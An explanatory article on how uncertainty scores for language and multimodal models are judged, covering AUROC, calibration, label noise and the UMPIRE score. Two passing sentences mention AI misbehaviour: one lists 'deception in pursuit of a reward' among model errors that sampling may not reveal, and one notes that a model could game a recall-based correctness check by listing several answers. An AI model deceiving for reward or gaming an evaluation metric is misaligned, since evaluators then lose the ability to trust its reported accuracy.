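# What makes a good uncertainty score for a generative model: discrimination, risk-linearity and coherence with the input

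## What an uncertainty score is and what is asked of it

Generative models produce text, images or sound in response to an input, which is text for large language models and can also include pictures, audio or video for multimodal models. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones, so users can't tell them apart by style. An uncertainty score is a number, computed for one input without access to the right answer, that is higher when the model's answer deserves more doubt. A system can use the score to decide when to withhold an answer, look something up, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. Papers often call the score an uncertainty metric, and many report confidence instead, which is high when uncertainty is low.

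*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than sixty methods for scoring uncertainty in language models and their predecessors. Choosing among them requires some idea of what a good score should do. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) lists properties that a good score for multimodal models should have, and tests its own score, also called UMPIRE, against them.

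One of their examples is a question about a photograph of a "No Littering" sign. The model answers "Parking", which is fluent and plausible for a street sign, but wrong. It gave "Parking" a high probability, so that probability would not have flagged the error. But when the researchers had the model answer the same question many times with some randomness, it also produced "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck". A score based on the disagreement among those answers would have flagged the answer as unreliable.

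### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

This approach is indirect because, as Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales explain in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), nobody can in practice build a model that directly yields a distribution over an infinite set of variable-length sequences.

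Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower probabilities even when the model is equally sure at every step. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each make an answer with probability 0.81, while twenty such tokens make one with probability 0.12. The usual remedy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar discuss in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), is to divide the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens. This assumes, for convenience, that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues also normalize by length in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), but concede that the method has little theory behind it, despite some success in practice.

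Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can yield a different answer on each run. Temperature controls the amount of randomness. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two tokens become 0.69 and 0.31, and at temperatures near zero the more likely token is drawn almost every time. Most experiments also exclude very unlikely tokens before drawing.

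Researchers typically generate the answer to be graded at a low temperature and the samples for the uncertainty score at a higher one. Lau and colleagues generated the answer at temperature 0.01, then drew fifty samples at temperature 1 to compute the score. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same, with a temperature of 0.1 for the answer and ten samples for the score. The score therefore describes how the model behaves on the question, while correctness is judged on a single answer that may not be among the samples. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes this distinction in its notation, which defines uncertainty for an input and confidence for an input together with an answer. The distinction does little harm in most studies, but a sampling-based uncertainty score can be high even when the graded answer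 is right.

### Deciding which answers are wrong

An uncertainty score can be computed without knowing the right answers, but evaluating the score requires them. A person or program has to compare each of the model's answers with a reference and give it a correctness label, right or wrong. There are several ways to do this.

The strictest test of correctness is exact match. Lau and colleagues use it for their main results, instructing the model to reply in a word or phrase and accepting a match with any of the reference answers. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser test, text overlap, and accepts an answer when its longest common subsequence with the reference gives an overlap above 0.5. As an alternative, it compares numerical representations of the two texts and requires a similarity above 0.9. Exact match and overlap both work poorly for full sentences, which share too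 few words with a short reference. Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed one, and asked for a yes or no on whether the two answers meant the same thing. They checked its judgements by hand. For a set of short biographies, they labelled all 150 factual claims themselves instead of using GPT-4, and found 45 wrong, a base error rate of 30%.

Labels can be wrong, and a wrong label counts against the score. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answers "1 October 1998", but the reference gives only the year. Exact match would mark that answer wrong and penalise a score that rightly gave it low uncertainty. Lau and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons with text overlap and with a GPT-4o judge in place of exact match, and UMPIRE outperformed the other scores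 each time. This is decent evidence that the ranking of the scores does not depend on the labelling method, at least for short answers to everyday questions about pictures.

### The main families of score

Sequence probability, the product described above, takes the least compute of the options because it needs only the answer the model was going to produce anyway. A low probability is taken as a sign of doubt. But a model can give high probability to a false answer, as in the "Parking" example.

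Length-normalised entropy, which comes from Malinin and Gales, draws several answers and averages their per-token uncertainty (the negative logarithm of each token's probability). It is high when the model spreads probability over different wordings. It can therefore overstate doubt about the answer when the wordings mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Semantic entropy, from *Semantic Uncertainty*, deals with that by grouping the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if, according to a second language model, each implies the other in the context of the question. The score is the entropy of the groups' probabilities, which is zero if every answer means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads more evenly over different meanings. A discrete variant counts the answers in each group instead, so it doesn't need token probabilities.

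EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced, does not use a second model. It takes the generative model's internal activation vector for each sampled answer and measures how widely these vectors spread, using the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, divided by the number of answers. Answers with similar meanings should have vectors that lie close together and so give a low score.

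Neighbourhood consistency varies the question rather than the random sampling. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) give a small second model the picture and the original model's answer, and it writes new questions that should have the same answer. They then put these questions to the original model and count how often its answer stays the same; frequent changes indicate uncertainty. They found the count informative even though many of the generated questions were not true rephrasings.

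Finally, the prompt can tell the model to give a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This is called stated, or verbalised, confidence. The numbers tend to be too high. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics problems. Its average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it got only 65.1% of the answers right. Wang and Zhang suggest that such numbers may reflect a learned way of speaking more than anything about the answer.

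UMPIRE belongs with the sampling-based scores: it adds the spread of the sampled answers to the model's own doubt about each.

### Confabulation

Scores built on repeated sampling assume that a model's errors vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions, sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes confabulation to training that rewards a fluent answer over an admission of ignorance.

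Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from misconceptions learned in training, deception in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These other errors can be the same on every run, so sampling may reveal no disagreement to measure. Lau and colleagues also exclude them from what UMPIRE is meant to detect.

The usual tests label answers only as right or wrong, so they penalize a sampling-based score for missing repeated errors, which it was not designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That is reasonable for confabulations alone. For a user who wants protection from all wrong answers, the measured figure is an estimate of performance rather than a lower bound, and it will probably drop on material where most of the model's errors are repeated.

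### What Lau and colleagues ask of a score

Most evaluations check whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones in its ranking and whether it is calibrated, meaning that its value, read as a probability, matches the observed rate of success. Wang and Zhang want a score to have both properties, and Hobelsberger and colleagues measure both. Lau and colleagues give a longer list, in which D marks what they call desiderata of effectiveness and G marks design guidelines.

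| Item | What the score should do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| D1: discrimination | Be higher for answers that are wrong than for answers that are right | AUROC: the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
| D2a: risk-linearity | Rise in a straight line with the error rate | CPC: sort answers into groups by score, then correlate the groups' scores with their error rates |
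| D2b: easy scaling to a probability | Match the error rate after a simple rescaling to between 0 and 1 that uses no correctness labels | ECE: the average gap between the rescaled score and the observed error rate across groups |
| G1: use across kinds of input and output | Work for text, images, audio and video without redesign; in a stricter version, also for generated images and sound | Repeat the D tests on each kind of input; for generated images and sound, correlate the score with an automatic rating of quality |
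| G2: coherence with the input | Reflect how well each answer fits everything the model was given | Keep the answers fixed, then blur the picture with noise, black it out or remove it, and recompute the score; its AUROC should fall |
| G3: low cost | Run fast, and preferably without any outside model | Time the computation beyond sampling, and note which extra tools it needs |

Risk-linearity is a looser requirement than calibration because the score can be in any units. EigenScore, for instance, averaged about −7.6 on one set of picture questions, which cannot be a probability of error. The error rate might still rise steadily with the score, and a user could then tell roughly how much risk a stricter cut-off would remove. D2b adds the step from such a score to an actual probability. This step matters in practice because a new application often comes with many questions but no marked answers.

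Lau and colleagues list coherence among the guidelines, whose weight they leave to the use case, rather than under effectiveness. A score can therefore be almost independent of the image and still count as effective. EigenScore, for example, hardly changed when they removed the image, yet it had the second-best average AUROC in their main comparison. This may be acceptable to someone who only wants errors flagged, but a score that ranks answers well without using the image must depend on something else about the test questions, which may not be present in the next set.

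### What a score costs

Cost has two parts: producing the sampled answers, and turning them into a number. Lau and colleagues timed the second part on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of everyday picture questions, using a single graphics processor. Semantic entropy and neighbourhood consistency took about 9 seconds per question beyond sampling. UMPIRE took about 0.0008 seconds. (The paper's text puts the gap at up to 1,000 times; the two figures imply something nearer 11,000.)

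Semantic entropy is slow because it compares meanings. Fifty sampled answers form 1,225 pairs, and if all the answers differ in meaning, the second language model has to examine every pair in both directions. UMPIRE needs only some arithmetic on a 50-by-50 table of numbers. The gap depends on the number of samples, though. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, did not recommend 50 answers. They used ten, which form just 45 pairs, so the 9 seconds would shrink to well under one if the time is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons.

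For UMPIRE itself nearly all of the cost lies in the sampling, and here the returns diminish quickly. These are the total times per question on VQAv2, including the generation of the answers:

| Sampled answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per question | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 3.48 | 8.38 |
| AUROC | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.876 |

Going from five samples to fifty multiplies the time by eight and adds 0.009 to the AUROC, a gain that would justify the extra time in few applications. Among scores that use a single answer, sequence probability took 0.23 seconds in the same test and reached an AUROC of 0.633, while stated confidence took 0.43 seconds and reached 0.572. So a second sample, which takes about a third of a second, improves the AUROC far more than the next forty-eight do.

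These times are for answers of a word or a phrase. Lau and colleagues also ran a model that reasons at length before answering, which produced an average of 1,740 tokens per answer. Five samples from such a model come to about 8,700 tokens per question, which makes it harder to claim that sampling takes little compute, as they acknowledge in their conclusion.

### Which models the tests used, and why closed ones are harder

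Most of these results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023 that is now several generations old. Lau and colleagues used Phi-4-multimodal for spoken questions and a 7-billion-parameter model related to LLaVA for video. They repeated some of the experiments on other open models, including a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and UMPIRE's AUROC stayed high throughout. The ordering of the scores will likely carry over to newer models, but the exact figures probably will not, because the mix of errors changes as models improve.

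The bigger obstacle to testing the strongest commercial models is limited access. As Wang and Zhang note, many of the interfaces to these models hide both the token probabilities and the internal activations, which rules out EigenScore, length-normalised entropy and UMPIRE in their ordinary form. Khan and Fu add that providers may cap the number of queries and that every query costs money, which makes heavy sampling unattractive too. These restrictions also change over time. GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but had become available by the time they published.

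The remaining methods are stated confidence, neighbourhood consistency and the discrete variant of semantic entropy. The discrete variant explains why Ou and colleagues' survey lists semantic entropy among the methods that need a model's internals, while Wang and Zhang's survey lists it among those that do not.

To score answers from GPT-4o, a closed model, Lau and colleagues ran them through LLaVA-1.5-13B and computed UMPIRE from that model's probabilities and activations. The result still beat GPT-4o's stated confidence. To test the effect of the substitution, they then treated LLaVA-1.5-13B as if it were closed and used six other models as stand-ins. AUROC was 0.840 to 0.875 with the stand-ins, close to the 0.876 obtained with LLaVA's own internals. The scaling to a probability got much worse, with the average gap between rescaled score and observed error rate rising from 0.026 to as much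 as 0.206, depending on the stand-in. They recommend the method mainly for ranking answers, and advise anyone who needs probabilities to obtain a small set of labelled answers first.

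## Discrimination: ranking wrong answers above right ones

Researchers test ranking more often than any other property. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation published since 2020 and found that about 60% report AUROC. Ou and colleagues list only ranking tests for most of the sampling-based scores in their catalogue.

Lau and colleagues write the requirement of discrimination as a probability that should be close to 1:

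P(score of a random wrong answer > score of a random right answer) ≈ 1

The probability on the left is the AUROC, which we can compute on a test set by counting pairs. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four right ones, with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one wrong and one right answer.

| Wrong answer's score | Right answers with a lower score | Pairs in the correct order |
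|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 2 |

Ten of the twelve pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so a score that gives every answer the same value has an AUROC of 0.5.

The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from another way to compute the same number. To act on a score, a user picks a threshold and flags every answer above it. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers flagged. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 flags two of the three wrong answers and none of the right ones. Lowering it to 0.35 adds only two right answers, and lowering it to 0.25 adds the last wrong answer. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold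 gives a curve that stays at 2/3 until half the right answers are flagged, then rises to 1. The area under it is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.83 again.

### Only the order counts

AUROC uses the scores only to compare one answer with another, so any change that keeps the answers in the same order leaves it unchanged. Squaring the seven scores gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 for the wrong answers and 0.25, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01 for the right ones, and ten of the twelve pairs are still in the correct order. AUROC therefore allows a fair comparison between EigenScore, whose values can be negative, and a score that runs from 0 to 100. But it gives no information about the scale of a score.

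*Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) proves that, for models that choose between two classes, a score reaches the highest possible AUROC if and only if it puts the inputs in the same order as their true probabilities of error. This is a reason to trust AUROC, even though it depends only on order. Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but the theorem shows that a record of which predictions were right is enough to judge the order, provided the test set is large and comes from the same source as the training data.

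*Position* (2026) objects that uncertainty has no ground truth and that researchers use correctness as a stand-in. Correctness is a legitimate stand-in for ranking, but the proof assumes that the labels are right, and labels for generated text are often wrong.

Even the best possible score can have an AUROC well below 1. Suppose half the questions in a test set carry a 10% risk of error and the other half a 40% risk, and no information available to the score separates them further. The best possible score then takes two values and has an AUROC of 0.70. On another test set, 0.70 might be a poor result. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and comparisons are safest between scores computed for the same model on the same questions.

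### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Lau and colleagues' largest test used the first 15,000 validation questions of VQAv2. They report both the AUROC and the detection rates at two false-alarm rates:

| Score | AUROC | Errors caught at 10% false alarms | Errors caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.751 | 36% | 5% |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.770 | 28% | 6% |
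| Semantic entropy | 0.835 | 57% | 18% |
| EigenScore | 0.853 | 60% | 22% |
| UMPIRE | 0.872 | 63% | 23% |

UMPIRE has the best figure in every column, but a user who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of right answers would still miss more than three quarters of the errors. Any score with the same AUROC, 0.872, would have similar detection rates if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width. The rates predicted on that assumption are 63% and 24%, almost exactly what Lau and colleagues found. Catching 90% of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate would, on the same assumption, require an AUROC of about 0.995.

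The table also shows that which of two scores performs better can depend on the threshold. Length-normalised entropy has a higher AUROC than neighbourhood consistency, but at 10% false alarms it catches fewer errors. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag most of the right answers, which few users would choose.

Two scores with the same AUROC can also fail in different ways. Suppose a score ranks every confabulation above every right answer but can't distinguish right answers from errors the model repeats every time. If a third of the errors are repeated, its AUROC is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.83, about the same as semantic entropy's on VQAv2. But it would catch 67% of errors at a 1% false-alarm rate, while semantic entropy catches 18%. Repeated errors therefore can't fully explain the modest detection rates in the table. Many of the errors that sampling does reveal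 must have scores that overlap with those of right answers.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base error rate. AUROC does not, because it compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how many there are of each. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and UMPIRE's threshold is set at 10% false alarms, it flags about 126 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so most flags are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the AUROC is the same, but the same threshold flags about 31 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so three in four flags are mistaken. Anyone who plans to have a person check flagged answers needs the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of the base error rate. Curves that track accuracy as a system rejects more answers combine all three.

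### Random errors in the labels

All of these figures depend on the correctness labels. Ilia and Aziz found that 61 of the 67 papers they examined use a program to label answers, and that only 14 of those 61 check the program against human judgement. The most common choice is a judge model such as GPT-4 (26 papers), followed by text overlap (19), exact or near-exact match (14) and similarity between numerical representations (11). In seven papers, they could not tell how answers were judged correct.

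How much harm a wrong label does depends on whether it has anything to do with the score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out both cases. In the harmless one, labelling mistakes are independent of the score. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to:

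measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Every score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order survives as long as *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive the special case in which right and wrong answers are equally common and each label has the same chance *p* of being flipped:

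measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With one label in ten flipped, a true AUROC of 0.872 would be measured as 0.80. Under the general formula, the drop is larger when errors are rare, because mislabelled right answers then make up a large share of the answers labelled wrong. The same 10% of flipped labels reduces 0.872 to 0.75 when a fifth of the answers are wrong, and to 0.62 when a twentieth are. The same rate of labelling mistakes will therefore lower the measured AUROC more as models improve.

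In this case the measured AUROC is biased towards 0.5, as Santilli and colleagues show in their appendix, although they call it "noisy but unbiased". The ordering of uncertainty scores by AUROC is preserved only on average. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that random mistakes can still favour one score over another on any one test set.

### When labels and scores share a bias

Labelling mistakes are harmful when they are related to the score. Suppose the labelling program looks at the seven answers from the first example and marks the right answer with a score of 0.5 as wrong. Four answers are now labelled wrong (0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3) and three right (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1), so 11 of the 12 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 0.92. If the program instead mislabels the right answer with a score of 0.1, the AUROC falls to 7/12, or 0.58. A score will therefore look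 better than it is if the labelling method tends to mark high-scoring answers as wrong, and worse if it tends to mark low-scoring ones as wrong.

The program that assigns the labels normally has no access to the score, so any relationship between its errors and the score has to come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Santilli and colleagues focus on length. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The usual overlap measure, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference (one in six) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (all of them). The result is 0.29, which fails a threshold of 0.5 or 0.3, so the correct answer is labelled wrong because it is a full sentence. Sequence probability is also lower for a full sentence, so a score based on it indicates more doubt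 and is wrongly credited with detecting an error.

To see how much this matters, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with four models of about 7 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, then labelled the answers in seven ways. They also had people mark 450 of the answers against the reference, with four people to each answer.

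Changing only how answers were labelled right or wrong changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. Sequence probability, its length-normalised version, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right, moved the most. Santilli and colleagues also used answer length as a score. It did about as well as serious methods when the labels came from text overlap or numerical similarity, but came last when they came from judge models. The judge models agreed best with the human markers. Most of the overlap and similarity measures agreed poorly, and some did not agree at all because an unsuitable threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold also varied between sets of questions.

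*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about overlap labels. When it replaced text overlap with a judge model that had been checked against human judgement, the measured performance of every method of detecting false answers dropped steeply. But it also reports that answer length can match far more complex detectors, and proposes it as a simple detection method. Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found length the weakest score once the labels were good.

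A model that doesn't know an answer may ramble, in which case length is real evidence of error. When a prompt asks for one complete sentence, length probably reflects phrasing more than correctness. Ielanskyi and colleagues found some support for length as a real signal. With labels from several judge models, length was among the three best scores in 31% of their comparisons, compared with 12.5% for EigenScore. So varying with length is not reason enough to reject a score. The problem arises when the labels vary with length for reasons unrelated to correctness.

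Length is also just the easiest shared influence to find. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have the same effect, by making the model less sure of its wording and reducing the answer's overlap with the reference. An answer's style might affect a judge model's verdict and also be related to the confidence the answering model states. Santilli and colleagues did not test either possibility.

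### How far labels disagree, and what choosing among them can do

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared the common labelling methods on standard question sets and found substantial disagreement among overlap measures, and between those measures and judge models. One cause is a fault in how a widely used implementation of two overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, handles short text. Both measures look for matching sequences of words, and the implementation returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. Most reference answers in these sets are one or two words long, so BLEU gives zero to many answers that match the reference exactly.

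*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a large disagreement of this kind. On 790 questions, word overlap marked 25.9% of a model's answers correct and left 36.5% as ambiguous, while a small judge model marked 54.6% correct. The ambiguous answers account for part of the gap. The AUROC of the score under test rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, which is within the margin of error. Labels can thus change a lot without much effect on the AUROC of a weak score. The formula for random mistakes predicts this, because such mistakes can only slightly lower an AUROC that is already close to 0.5.

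A strong score has more to lose. Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty scores on the answers of four models to 300 factual questions, some of them ambiguous, with human labels as the standard. They then replaced the human labels with automatic ones of varying quality. Averaged over their twelve combinations of model and question set, the results were as follows:

| Quality of the automatic labels | Average place of the truly best score, out of 7 | Average place of the truly worst score |
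|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Bad | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Bad labels put the best and worst scores at about the same place, near the middle, so the resulting ranking is close to worthless. Exact match was one of the bad labelling methods for one of the models on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, and text overlap was good, middling or bad depending on the measure and threshold. Ilia and Aziz also found that a labelling method's agreement with human labels only roughly predicts how well it will rank the scores, because it matters which answers the method gets wrong.

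Their samples are small, though, with only 100 questions per combination. If half the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Some of the scores that came first under human labels were probably lucky and would have ranked a little lower under any second set of labels. Luck can't explain the contrast between good and bad labels, since it affects both.

If labels can reorder the scores, a researcher can choose labels that suit a favoured one. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much there is to gain. They took the average over several judge models as their reference, counted how often each of 14 scores came in the top three, and then counted again with the labelling method that suited that score best. Thirteen of the 14 improved. These are some of them:

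| Score | In the top three, averaged judge models | In the top three, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Sequence probability | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| EigenScore | 12.5% | 25.0% |

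This is the most that anyone could gain by choosing, and it is not evidence that anyone has done so on purpose. A researcher who tries a few thresholds and keeps the one that gives the clearest result makes the same selection without being dishonest. A lead of one or two places in a published comparison is therefore weak evidence unless the paper shows that the lead holds under several kinds of label.

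### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Santilli and colleagues recommend using judge models and checking them against human markers before each new task. They acknowledge that results can depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Using the same model as judge and to help compute the score is particularly risky, since its mistakes may then affect both the judgments and the score. Their alternative, which takes less compute, is to measure only the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. This removes the penalty for long answers, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

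Scores trained on labelled answers, such as probes, can learn the mistakes of whatever produced the labels. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) therefore uses a judge model from one family to label the training questions and a judge from another family to label the test questions. This helps only to the extent that the two families make different mistakes.

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judge models with different prompts, computing the AUROC separately with each one's labels, and averaging the results. With a single judge, they found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between published scores. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging in their experiments cost only about $40. Averaging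 cancels out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not a preference that all the judges share.

They also propose tasks on which a program can check correctness exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests or text that must meet stated constraints. This removes the labelling problem for those tasks. It doesn't show which score is best for factual questions, and their results suggest that the best score varies by task. No score did best everywhere, and simple ones were often competitive, especially outside question answering. They summarise results across tasks with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each combination of model and task counts as a game between two scores, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one that the higher-rated score wins. The ratings are easy to read, but they depend on which tasks are included.

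None of this helps when the reference answer is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious faults in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most. One asks what the kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are types of, and gives the answer as "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". Another asks for an actor but lists spellings of the Scottish county of Sutherland as answers. A judge model that follows its instructions will mark the correct answer to such a question wrong. So would Santilli and colleagues' human markers, who were told to ignore their own knowledge and compare the answer only with the reference. Disagreement among judges is an easy way to find and remove some of these questions, but it can't reveal a faulty reference that all the judges accept.

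Lau and colleagues marked VQAv2 answers by exact match, which did badly in Ilia and Aziz's test. It is less risky here because the answers are so short that their length can't vary much. But a correct three-word answer is still marked wrong if the references have one word, and UMPIRE's measure of the model's doubt uses raw sequence probability, which falls as answers get longer. This could inflate UMPIRE's AUROC, though two checks suggest that the effect is small. UMPIRE also leads when answers are labelled by text overlap or by GPT-4o, and when Lau and colleagues adjusted its probabilities for length, its AUROC on VQAv2 fell only from 0.882 to 0.875. Neither check used human markers, so nobody knows how many of the errors that UMPIRE appears to miss are correct answers labelled as wrong. If such labelling mistakes are random, its true AUROC is higher than 0.872.

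## Risk-linearity: whether the score rises in step with the error rate

A user who rejects the most doubtful answers will want to know how much risk that removes. AUROC can't show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Hobelsberger and colleagues compared sequence probability with CoCoA, a score that multiplies the model's doubt about its answer by the disagreement among sampled answers. The two scores ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.836 for sequence probability and 0.844 for CoCoA. But when the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and read them as probabilities, sequence probability was off by 0.122 on average and CoCoA by 0.062.

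Risk-linearity concerns the size of the score as well as its order. Lau and colleagues write it as:

P(answer is wrong | score = s) ≈ b0 + b1 × s, with b1 > 0

The left side is the error rate among answers with score s. The constant b1 is how much this error rate rises per unit of score, and b0 sets the height of the line.

Linearity makes the effect of a threshold predictable. Suppose a system rejects answers with scores above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces the error rate of the most doubtful answers it still accepts by 0.2 × b1, and lowering it again to 0.4 reduces that rate by the same amount. The error rate across all accepted answers may fall less evenly. Under linearity, any set of answers chosen by score alone has an expected error rate of b0 + b1 × (average score in the set). The overall error rate therefore falls linearly with the average accepted score, but that average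 falls evenly with the threshold only if the scores are evenly spread. If nine answers in ten score below 0.2, moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 will barely change the overall error rate. A user without labels also doesn't know b0 or b1, and so can't calculate the error rate from the scores even when the relationship is linear.

### Computing CPC and ECE

To test for risk-linearity, Lau and colleagues sort the test questions by score and divide them into 50 groups of equal size. For each group they record the highest score and the error rate, which gives 50 points. The calibration Pearson correlation (CPC) is the ordinary correlation between these two quantities across the 50 groups. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and negative if the error rate tends to fall as the score rises.

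A second test checks how easily the score becomes a probability. The researchers take 5% of the questions, without labels, find the lowest and highest scores among them, and apply min-max scaling:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The expected calibration error (ECE) then averages the gaps between scaled score and error rate, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average scaled score − error rate|

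With some labelled answers, Platt scaling can take the place of min-max scaling. It turns the score into a probability through an S-shaped curve:

P(answer is wrong | score = s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + c))

A program chooses the numbers *a* and *c* that best fit the labelled answers. Lau and colleagues used a random fifth of each test set for this, computed the ECE on the rest, and averaged over ten random splits. These are the averages for their five sets of questions about images:

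| Score | CPC | ECE after min-max scaling (no labels) | ECE after Platt scaling (with labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.527 | 0.282 | 0.043 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.765 | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.636 | 0.194 | 0.036 |
| EigenScore | 0.789 | 0.222 | 0.049 |
| UMPIRE | 0.907 | 0.070 | 0.029 |

UMPIRE has the best average in every column, but a different score comes second in each. EigenScore has the second-highest CPC but one of the worst ECEs without labels. The error rate rises fairly steadily with EigenScore, but it does not go from 0 to 1 as min-max scaling requires.

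UMPIRE leads on average, but not on every test set. Including the audio and video questions, it has the lowest unlabelled ECE on five of eight test sets. With labels, neighbourhood consistency does slightly better than UMPIRE on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and semantic entropy does better on MathVista, which contains mathematics problems with figures.

### What min-max scaling assumes

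Min-max scaling treats the answer with the lowest score as certainly right and the one with the highest score as certainly wrong. Lau and colleagues note that it works best when the unlabelled questions include both very easy and very hard ones, and that outliers can distort it. One of their test sets, VQA-RAD, has 450 questions about radiology images. Five percent of that is about 22 questions, and only two of them, those with the lowest and highest scores, determine the scale.

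As a simple precaution, Hobelsberger and colleagues lower any score above the 98th percentile to that value before scaling. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes a version that clips new scores to between 0 and 1 if they fall outside the range seen earlier. Neither precaution adds information about the actual error rate.

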